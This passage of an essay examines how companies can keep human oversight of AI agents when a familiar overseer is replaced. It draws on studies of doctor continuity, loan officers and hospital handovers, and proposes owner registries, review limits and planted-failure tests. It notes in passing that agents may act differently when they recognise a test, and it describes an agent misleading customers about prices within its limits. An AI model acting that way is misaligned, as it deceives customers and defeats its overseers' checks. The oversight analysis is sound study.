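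Schwab compared these patients with others who had been with their doctors equally long but whose doctors never deployed. After a deployment, patients used 3 to 5% more physician services. The share who saw a specialist in a given quarter rose by 1.7 percentage points, from a base of 33%. The deployment made little difference to the patients, about a third of the total, who had never met their assigned doctor, which suggests that the increase came from losing the relationship rather than from general disruption at the clinic.

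The averages hide a lot of variation. Many healthy patients lost nothing, while diabetic patients, who need several kinds of care coordinated, had a rise of 22%. Schwab found no measurable change in emergency visits, hospital admissions or recorded illness, so the new doctors seem to have coped without obvious harm, partly by sending more people to specialists. The rise in total services shrank with time, and by the third year Schwab could no longer distinguish it from zero. (Fewer patients remained in the data by then, and the number of visits stayed up.)

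Schwab also retells a doctor's story from Twitter. A long-time patient seemed depressed and had slipped back in his efforts to quit smoking. The doctor knew he was fond of his dog, asked about it and learned that it had died. The doctor "prescribed" another dog, and the symptoms went away. A successor working from the same medical record might well have prescribed a drug or referred him to a specialist. Either response would have been competent, and Tomas will probably make many such decisions in his first months.

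### The argument for replaceability

If Tomas can catch up eventually, perhaps the company could arrange things so that he has caught up on the first day. The argument that it could has three premises:

1. What a familiar overseer contributes is information.
2. People can record that information, or work it out from records.
3. Someone or something will read it and act on it in time.

A company can replace familiarity if the knowledge that familiarity provides is information, a record contains it, and a monitor can act on it. All three have to be true of the same piece of knowledge. That the architect was waiting for a permit was information a monitor could have acted on, but no record contained it.

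The premises may also hold for one part of familiarity but not another, since a record of how the agent tends to go wrong differs from a record of what its operator meant.

### Whether it is only information

A doctor who has seen the same patient for 15 years may know more about her and try harder for her. A record could give a new doctor that knowledge, but it could not make the new doctor try as hard.

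Medicine has plenty of evidence that long relationships between doctors and patients are associated with better outcomes. *Continuity of care with doctors* (Pereira Gray, Sidaway-Lee and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 22 studies from nine countries, and 18 of them found significantly lower mortality among patients who kept seeing the same doctor. None of the studies was a randomized trial, and they measured continuity in such different ways, over periods from a weekend in hospital to 17 years, that the reviewers couldn't combine them into one estimate.

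The main worry is that illness can reduce continuity, rather than low continuity leading to death. The most common measure of continuity is the share of a patient's visits that are with the doctor she sees most. Suppose eight of her ten visits are with her own doctor, a score of 80%. Then she becomes gravely ill, sees other doctors ten times in a few months, and dies. Her score has fallen to 40%, and in the data low continuity appears to have preceded her death. Five of the studies repeated their analysis with a delay, or without any overlap, between the period when continuity was measured and the period when deaths were counted, and all five still found the association. Pereira Gray and colleagues also point out that studies that find no effect may be less likely to be published.

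The measured benefit of continuity also depends on how continuity is defined. *Mortality and continuity of care* (Geroldinger, Sauter and colleagues, 2018) found that among 51,717 Austrians on diabetes drugs, higher continuity across all kinds of doctors was associated with higher mortality, while continuity with general practitioners showed no association. *Continuity of care, measurement and association with hospital admission and mortality* (Hetlevik, Holmås and Monstad, 2021) argues that the usual measure may overstate the benefit.

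Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues (2021), in *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality*, measured continuity by how long patients had been with their doctor rather than by counting visits. They could look this up for 4.55 million people because nearly all Norwegians register with a named doctor. Compared with patients in their first year with a doctor, the odds of dying in 2018 were 8% lower after two or three years and 25% lower after more than 15. Emergency hospital admissions followed much the same pattern.

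These results depend heavily on statistical adjustment. In the raw data, patients who had kept a doctor for more than 15 years had four times the odds of dying that newcomers had, presumably in large part because they were 56 years old on average and the newcomers were 35. After adjustment for age, illness, education and several other things, their odds were 25% lower. A small flaw in the adjustment could therefore matter, and Sandvik and colleagues concede that their measure of illness is far from perfect. They take the steady improvement with each additional year as a sign that continuity is the cause, but people who stay in one place for 15 years may also have steadier lives, which could produce the same pattern. A more recent review, *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*, estimates that continuity probably reduces premature mortality by 10 to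 15%, and rates the certainty of that evidence as moderate.

If the effect is real, either the doctor knows things that aren't in the record, or something other than knowledge is helping. Better access to records can't be the main cause, because a Norwegian patient's record usually moves with her to a new doctor, and colleagues in a group practice share one system.

Hjortdahl (1992), in *Continuity of care*, asked 133 Norwegian doctors to rate how well they knew the patients in 30 consecutive consultations, and how responsible they felt for them. Building extensive knowledge of a patient took at least one year and often five, or else four or five visits within the last year. The sense of responsibility grew faster and depended more on the frequency of visits than on the number of years. The doctors rated themselves, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that the same visits build both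 knowledge and responsibility, which is why the mortality studies can't separate the two explanations.

A randomized trial at India's largest commercial bank helps separate the effect of knowing a borrower from the effect of regular contact. Schoar's *The Personal Side of Relationship Banking in India* reports that small-business borrowers repaid much better when someone from the bank called them regularly, whether the caller was one assigned manager or a randomly chosen member of a small team. If the improvement depended mainly on one person's accumulated knowledge of the borrower, the team should have done clearly worse.

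However, that benefit came from the borrowers, who became less willing to default on someone they had dealt with. Patients may likewise tell a trusted doctor more than they tell a stranger. An agent presumably doesn't confide more in the architect than in Tomas, or work harder out of loyalty to her, so this benefit of familiarity should be missing when people oversee agents.

The overseer's commitment still matters. The architect looked in the archive because she had a stake in the result. Tomas can't get that motive from a record, and a company can't create it just by putting his name in a register. In 2014, a group of 139 English medical practices tried assigning a named doctor to every patient aged 75 or over. Sandvik and colleagues report that after two years, personal continuity hadn't improved and emergency admissions hadn't fallen.

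Familiarity with an agent is mostly information, more so than familiarity with a patient. But it also gives the overseer a reason to check on the agent. A company may be able to supply that reason separately, for example by holding someone accountable for the agent's failures. The Argentine loan officers hid bad news about borrowers they knew well, which suggests that the person closest to the work may not be the best one to hold accountable.

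### Soft and hard information

Researchers who study lending distinguish hard information from soft, which is useful for asking what people can record. Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, define hard information as quantitative, easy to store and possible to pass on impersonally, with content that doesn't depend on how it was collected. Soft information lacks these properties. A credit score is hard information, and a loan officer's sense that a shopkeeper is honest is soft.

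The number of messages the architect's agent archived is hard information, while her knowledge that a certain client writes "no rush" when he is annoyed is soft. She could write this down for Tomas, but he would still have to learn when the client really means "no rush".

The economist Jeremy Stein argued in an influential 2002 paper that soft information is hard to pass on within a bank, which affects how banks organize themselves and how large they can grow. In *Do Relationships Matter?*, Drexler and Schoar (2014) tested what happens when a bank has to pass it on because the person who holds it has left.

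The study followed 187,000 clients of BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile, from 2006 to 2008. The loans had practically no collateral. A central department rated each client's risk from hard information. The loan officer visited the business and estimated how much the client could afford to repay each month, largely from figures that nobody formally recorded. Each officer had 339 active clients on average.

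In an ordinary month, 5.98% of clients got a new loan, and 4.04% of clients who were up to date missed a payment. The table shows how these shares changed, in percentage points, while the client's usual officer was temporarily away and after the officer had left permanently.

| Why the officer was away | Officers | Clients getting a new loan | Clients missing a payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
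| Serious illness | 32 | −1.19 | +0.95 |
| Maternity leave | 33 | −1.03 | +0.76 |
| Dismissal | 26 | −1.77 | +0.92 |
| Resignation | 15 | −0.67 | +1.16 |

Officers who fell ill had no chance to brief anyone, while those who resigned gave a few weeks' notice. Those who resigned also had a reason to leave things in order, because their profession is small and staff at different banks know each other. Their clients lost the least access to credit. Drexler and Schoar conclude that people can hand over soft information if they have both the time and the incentive.

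That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 15 officers resigned, and the researchers inferred the briefings from the circumstances. The difference between a drop of 0.67 and one of 1.19 could easily be due to chance. Maternity leave gives the most warning of all, yet access to credit fell almost as much during it as during illness. Clients applied for more loans in the month before the leave, so the officers may have prepared by lending early instead of briefing a substitute.

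Dismissals are different because part of the drop that followed them was an improvement for the bank. Some of the dismissed officers had been renewing bad loans, and their successors stopped.

Late payments rose whatever the reason for the officer's absence, and at least as much after a resignation as after other absences. Again, something other than information seems to have been lost. An officer who tells her successor what a borrower is like still can't make the borrower feel any obligation to the successor.

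Clients with good records lost less when their officer fell ill. The drop in new loans was less than half as large for clients with bigger loans as for small clients with low credit scores, so a replacement could manage fairly well where the bank had plenty of hard information. How long a client had been with the officer made surprisingly little difference. Schwab similarly found that a recent visit mattered more to the military patients than a long relationship, at least within the range of about two to four years that he could compare. Someone who worked closely with an agent last month may be harder to replace than someone who has nominally owned it for years.

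### What Tomas can find out by testing

Tomas can test the agent by running many copies of it and seeing which ones fail, roughly as if a loan officer could lend to a thousand copies of a borrower and see which ones defaulted. The comparison with doctors and bankers is weakest here.

He can copy the agent and its memory into a test mailbox of 60 messages, with a permit decision, a tax notice and a letter from a court planted among the newsletters. He then runs it on 60 such mailboxes, varying the wording each time. If the agent files every notice correctly, he can be 95% confident that it goes wrong in fewer than about 5% of runs like these. If it misfiles any, he has found a tendency to make errors in an afternoon, when the architect might have needed months to notice it. The copies can all work at once, and their mistakes don't affect real clients.

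But the tests show only how the agent handles the messages he thinks to plant. He knows to try official notices because her corrections are in the log. The test mailbox also has no clients who write back, and the agent might behave differently if its model recognizes the setup as a test.

He can also question the agent as often as he likes. If he asks what the architect cared about, it can draw on its memory files, and he can check the answer against them. Its explanations of its own past choices are less reliable, as Anthropic found when it investigated its models' intrusions. Questioning the agent also can't reveal anything she never told it.

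Agents can also change overnight, which patients rarely do. If the provider replaces the model the evening before Tomas starts, the architect's knowledge of its errors and his list are both out of date. But he can rerun his 60 mailboxes in the morning and compare the results. A saved set of tests can therefore be a better guide to an agent's error tendencies than a person's memory.

The architect's knowledge of what the office wants and what its normal work looks like would still apply after the change of model, but it is harder to get from records. Tomas can work out many of the office's norms from a year of transcripts, particularly if he uses a language model to search them for patterns. But he may also mistake some of the agent's uncorrected errors for norms.

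The premise about recording is therefore true for most of what people know about an agent's errors, since they can reconstruct it even when nobody wrote it down. It is partly true for local norms, but it is false for intentions the operator never expressed, unless someone asks her about them while she is still available and remembers them.

### Reading the record and making use of it

Anthropic's unread transcripts showed that a company can have the right information and not benefit from it. Even a person who reads the record may learn less from it than someone who knows the background.

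Code review is a good place to look for the effect of familiarity, because every reviewer can see the same proposed change and file history. Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, used a classifier to sort 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects by whether they were useful to the code's author. Reviewers who had worked with a file before gave useful comments more often than those new to it. The share of useful comments also rose steeply during a reviewer's first year at the company and then levelled off. That share was smaller for changes that touched more files.

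Later work gives less support to familiarity. In *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, Turzo and Bosu (2023) labelled 2,500 comments from an open-source project by hand. They found no significant link between a reviewer's experience with the file and the usefulness of the comment, although general coding experience did help. Comments tended to be *less* useful when the author and the reviewer had often reviewed each other's work. The Microsoft sample may have been large enough to reveal an effect that 2,500 comments could not, or the two projects' habits may differ. Both studies rate only the comments that reviewers made, so they miss the serious faults that reviewers overlooked, which matter more for oversight.

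The best evidence that a good procedure can pass knowledge to somebody new comes from hospitals. When a shift ends, the doctor who has looked after a patient all day hands over to one who may never have met the patient. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested a structured handover called I-PASS with doctors in training at nine children's hospital programs in the United States and Canada.

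The letters stand for the steps of the handover. The outgoing doctor states how ill the patient is, gives a summary, lists what still needs doing, and explains what might go wrong and what to do if it does. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back, a step called "synthesis by receiver". The doctors did this in writing and aloud. They also had a two-hour workshop, practice sessions and feedback from senior staff who watched them.

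The study compared six months before the program with the same calendar months a year later, across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Errors that harmed a patient fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before, so the doctors weren't simply spending more time on them.

The study had no separate control group, so part of the improvement might have happened anyway. But harm that no one could have prevented stayed about the same, at 3.0 per 100 admissions in the first period and 2.8 in the second. If patients had been less ill in the second period, or the staff less thorough in recording problems, that figure would probably have fallen too. The doctors who classified the incidents didn't know which period each one came from, though two of them judging the same incident agreed only about 70% of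 the time. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. Because the program introduced the form along with training and extra attention, nobody can say how much each contributed to the effect.

A better handover doesn't always lead to measurably better results. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* that handovers in orthopedic surgery were still much more complete 18 months after the I-PASS program began, but readmissions didn't change significantly. Readmission has many other causes, so this is weak evidence against the method. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* also raises the question of whether experienced doctors will keep using the method, since the original trial involved only trainees.

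I-PASS also can't show what share of a familiar doctor's knowledge reaches the new doctor. To measure that, the study would have needed some patients whose doctor never left and others whose new doctor got no handover. The doctors' knowledge was also only hours or days old, while the architect's took a year to build up.

Still, the trial suggests why a complete log isn't enough for Tomas. A log contains everything in the order it happened. In a handover, somebody who knows the patient picks out the few things that matter tonight, and the listener has to show he has understood them before taking over. If the architect had spent two and a half minutes on the same steps, the permit would almost certainly have come up as unfinished work.

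Software could do some of this for a fleet. It can read all 5,000 runs, which Tomas can't, and draw up a summary and a list of unfinished work. Acting in time is harder, as the PocketOS deletion and OpenAI's delay in stopping a flagged run both showed. So a company can't assume that someone will read the information and act on it. This happens only when somebody's job includes reading the record at a particular moment and that person has the authority to act.

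I-PASS also depends on a doctor who already knows the patient and is there to explain. The architect can do that for Tomas before she moves away. If an agent's last owner left the company a year ago, its new overseer has only the log.

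## Ways to keep some familiarity in a fleet

A company can't hire an architect for every agent, but it can give each new overseer more than a log to work from. The table lists five arrangements between one-to-one oversight and anonymous review. Companies already use some of them with AI agents, but nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing any of them with anonymous review.

| Arrangement | What it adds | Main cost | Evidence with AI agents |
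| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A named owner for each agent | Someone who can say what the agent is for | The owner's time | In use, but its effect on missed failures is unknown |
| A small group of agents per person | Knowledge of errors and local norms | Cover for absences | Tested only with developers running their own agents, without measuring missed failures |
| Tiers of operators and reviewers | Intent from below, independence from above | Waiting | In use at AI companies, with no comparison |
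| Written handovers | Whatever the old owner can put into words | Time to write and read them | Only proposed; the trials were in hospitals |
| Planned rotation | A second view | Relearning | Only proposed; the studies were of auditors and bankers |

### A name for every agent

An agent can outlast everyone who worked with it, so *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date. The agent stops on that date unless someone renews it.

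An expiry date stops a forgotten agent, but it may also stop a useful one because its owner is on holiday. The one-line purpose preserves a little of the owner's intent, but the architect's would probably be "sort the office's mail", which leaves out the permit.

Writing an owner's name in a register is quick, but getting to know an agent takes time. The company with 500 agents that each do 20 runs a day could give every agent its own owner. If each owner spent ten minutes a day reading two of their agent's runs, the owners would read 1,000 runs a day, five times as many as the company's two reviewers. This would take 83 hours a day, or about ten full-time jobs.

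Agent registries differ on whether an agent needs an owner. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a system for managing agents' identities, requires a "sponsor", who is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. A technical owner, who manages the agent's settings and credentials, is optional. An employee who creates an agent without naming a sponsor usually becomes the sponsor. A group can also be a sponsor, which gives every member a sponsor's powers. This helps when one member is away, but a group of sixty may include nobody who has ever looked at the agent's work.

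Amazon's cloud business, AWS, requires a name, a type and a technical description for each record in its agent registry, but the registry has no field for an owner. It does show which account created the record, though many people may share an account. Companies can add their own fields, and their administrators can set the criteria for approving a record, so a company can require each record to name an owner.

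When a sponsor leaves the company, Microsoft's system transfers the agent to the sponsor's manager. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that the manager isn't told unless the company has set up notifications. The agent keeps running with the same permissions, and the registry lists a responsible person who may not know the agent exists. Microsoft offers three automatic tasks: an email to the manager, an email to any other sponsors, and the transfer itself. The manager may learn from these that she now has an agent, but not how it tends to go wrong.

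It is hard to say how many agents have no owner, because the available figures come from surveys that security vendors paid for. These vendors sell tools for finding and controlling agents, so they benefit from alarming results. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), only 15% of organizations reported that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The most common answer was between 26% and 50% of agents. Another of its surveys, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), covers agents that would not appear in a register at all.

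The closest non-vendor figures come from a poll by ISACA (2026), a professional association, of more than 3,400 people in fields such as IT audit and security. One in five didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm at their organization, and 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt one after a security incident. ISACA sells AI training, so it has some stake in the results. The poll also asked about AI systems in general, and a company can have an owner for every agent without its auditors knowing who would be held responsible for harm.

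### Small groups and second views

Suppose the same company has 20 people who each read 20 transcripts a day. If they all draw from the whole fleet, each of them sees a particular agent about once every 25 working days. If each person instead reads only from her own 25 agents, she sees each one about four times a week. The total amount of reading is the same, but she now has a chance to learn what is normal for each agent. The benefit should be larger if her 25 agents do similar work.

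When the person who oversees a fleet of agents is ill, someone has to cover for her, and a colleague who does this once a year won't be familiar with them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the US rule for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active license. Anyone who falls short has to work 40 hours under supervision before returning. A company could similarly have each substitute review some of the agents' runs every month.

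Regular cover also provides some of the benefits of rotation. If two people swap groups for one week each quarter, each reads about four runs from every unfamiliar agent. Four runs are too few to get to know an agent, but about 100 runs of similar work across the group are enough to notice a common mistake that the regular overseer has come to accept. A short swap should also avoid much of the damage that permanent rotation did at the Indian bank, because the regular overseer comes back and remains responsible. The Argentine loan officers became more honest when they expected a successor, and expecting a colleague's visit might have a similar effect.

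### Operators below and reviewers above

In a tiered system, operators stay close to the work and reviewers above them handle whatever looks serious. If a monitor flags the architect's agent for archiving 214 messages, a reviewer in another department can ask her why. She can explain in a minute that she wanted the newsletters archived, but not the planning bulletin among them. The reviewer still has to make his own decision, because the manager with forty agents that botch refunds might also have an explanation ready.

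With tiered review, people can end up reading very few of the transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of internal agents a week. Other AI systems filter and summarize these, and people read about 50. Only one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so these reviewers read roughly one in every one or two million. This presumably leaves out what employees see of their own agents' work. But if the filters discard a bad run and the employee using the agent doesn't notice it, nobody else will.

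People also slow the work down. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company racing its competitors will therefore be tempted to remove the human tiers, whether or not they catch anything.

### Handing over an agent

The hospital handovers took only two and a half minutes per patient, but they covered a single shift. An agent's previous owner would have months of mistakes, dropped checks and unfinished work to explain. At half an hour per agent, someone leaving a group of 25 would need twelve and a half hours to hand them all over.

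People who are about to leave have little reason to do this well. The company could instead ask her to update a page of notes each time she renews an agent's expiry date, so that her successor has something recent even if she leaves suddenly. The company could also pause the agent until the new owner has explained the main points back to someone. Neither idea has been tested in a trial.

### A limit on reviews

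None of these people can use what they know if they have too much to review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum review load for each person, set by level of risk and period of time. If the work exceeds the limit, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. To see whether the limit holds, the company tracks how long items have been in the queue, how long reviewers spend on each decision, and how often they escalate or overrule.

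The company needs to track both the age of the queue and the time per decision. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day and needs ten minutes for each decision, so he can make 36 a day. If 60 requests arrive each day and he keeps taking ten minutes, 120 are waiting after five days, and the newest will wait more than three working days. If he instead decides all 60 each day, there is no backlog, but he spends only six minutes on each, and a company that tracked only the age of the queue would miss this.

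Reid and colleagues don't say what the limit should be, and they don't report testing one. The right number would depend on who is reviewing. Two minutes may be plenty for an owner who recognizes the task but far too little for a stranger, so the time spent doesn't indicate whether either would notice a failure.

### Planted failures

Reid and colleagues also recommend testing this by slipping known failures into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The company can invent these failures or replay real ones from its records. Before replaying a real one, it has someone work out the right answer without time pressure. It also has to make sure that a planted action isn't carried out if a reviewer approves it.

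Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted failures, an estimated detection rate of 60%. The standard error, which measures how much chance affects the estimate, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. A 95% range extends roughly two standard errors in each direction. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives a range of 39% to 78%. If the reviewers catch only nine of 20 next quarter, the drop may be due to chance. Catching 120 of 200 would narrow the range to between 53% and 67%, but at ten minutes per case, the test would take about 33 hours of reviewing.

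Even a rough estimate is useful. If the same reviewers found six genuine bad runs last month, and they catch 60% of the bad runs they read, there were probably about ten in their queue and they missed four. Across the full range of estimated catch rates, the total could have been anywhere from eight to 15, and chance variation in the six adds further uncertainty.

The number of false alarms matters too, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches all 20. Gan and Gan give an example in which reviewers catch 21.5% of errors while wrongly rejecting 5% of good work. If the same reviewers become more suspicious and reject 20% of good work, they catch 50.6% of errors, though they are no better at telling good work from bad. So a company should also record how often reviewers reject harmless runs.

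In a similar test, reported in *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a panel of AI judges' ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two, so a company can raise or lower its measured detection rate by choosing easier or harder failures. The experts also often recognized a bad rating without changing their own. Rating a video is much simpler than reviewing an agent's run, so the 44% figure is weak evidence of how often people would catch an agent's failures.

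Reviewers also need testing without their usual monitor. Gan and Gan point to a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so the drop may reflect a change in the patients or the doctors' effort rather than in the doctors' skill. But if a company only tests reviewers with the monitor's help, it won't know how well they could do when the monitor fails. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws to measure what monitors and people miss together.

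Planted failures could also show how much is lost when strangers oversee an agent. The architect could supply ten for her own agent, such as one involving an archived permit bulletin. Reviewers who catch 12 of the 20 general failures but only one of her ten are reasonably good at their job but know very little about her office. A company could also test agents' owners and strangers on the same failures. If the owners caught 16 of 20 and the strangers 12, the difference could easily be chance, but 80 and 60 out of 100 would be fairly convincing. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for AI agents.

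### Blame without power

A named owner may also be a convenient person to blame. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for someone who is "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm". The manager who silently inherits an agent in Microsoft's system is in this position, since the registry will show her as the owner if the agent deletes a customer's records the next day.

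Owners who know about their agents can have the same problem. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted every agent to have a clear owner who could stop it, but said it is hard for the people responsible to oversee every agent and decision. ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information* reports an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, two thirds of whom said they had to answer for AI systems they couldn't realistically supervise. IBM sells products for managing AI, but the complaint is believable.

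Passi and Singh would assign authority and resources along with the responsibility. The company has to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun, inspect its records or contest a result before anyone relies on it. It also has to count this work as part of the person's job and provide time and training for it. Reid and colleagues would also let reviewers roll back actions and force a return to manual work.

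By this standard, Microsoft's sponsor has some power, because she can disable an agent. But she can't change its settings, and the system doesn't set aside time for her to oversee it. An owner who spends ten minutes a week on each of 40 agents needs almost seven hours. If her employer won't free up that time, she should be able to refuse some agents, and a review limit would give her grounds to do so without relying on her courage.

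*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) proposes a legal arrangement that would let one person answer for many agents. In its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a registry ties each agent to an identified person or organization. The responsible person approves rules in advance, and software outside the agent's control checks each governed act against them before it happens. The software can allow the act, deny it, forward it or escalate it to that person. The paper compares the responsible person to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The trades are fairly attributed to the investor, even though the investor doesn't watch each one.

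This addresses the lack of power better than a name in a register does, because her decisions take effect before the agent acts. If she revokes an agent's authority, its sub-agents lose theirs too. If an agent produces a large number of escalations, it gets tighter limits or needs a second approver. But she can only write rules for problems she anticipates. Blycha and colleagues discuss an agent that runs an online business and stays within its spending limit and its list of approved partners while misleading customers about prices. They would add a model that checks acts against broader standards, such as whether a price is misleading, but it would have no more information about the architect's permit than any other monitor.

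AULA might also make the blame worse, because it records who gave each approval. If someone approved a bad action without reading the request, the record would identify her. It might not include the fact that she had 60 requests that day and time to review only 36, unless the company also tracked her workload.

Blycha and colleagues expect that software could learn from an owner's past decisions, which might preserve some of her judgment after she leaves. The software could tighten an agent's limits but couldn't loosen them by itself. If she always approved a certain kind of act, it could suggest a new rule, and once she accepted the rule, it would stop requesting her approval for such acts. This would save time for an owner who had studied each request, but one who had approved them all without reading would lose her last chance to notice a bad one. Their design does not cover the quality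 of her judgment. It is still a proposal, and they plan to compare some versions of it in a simulation.
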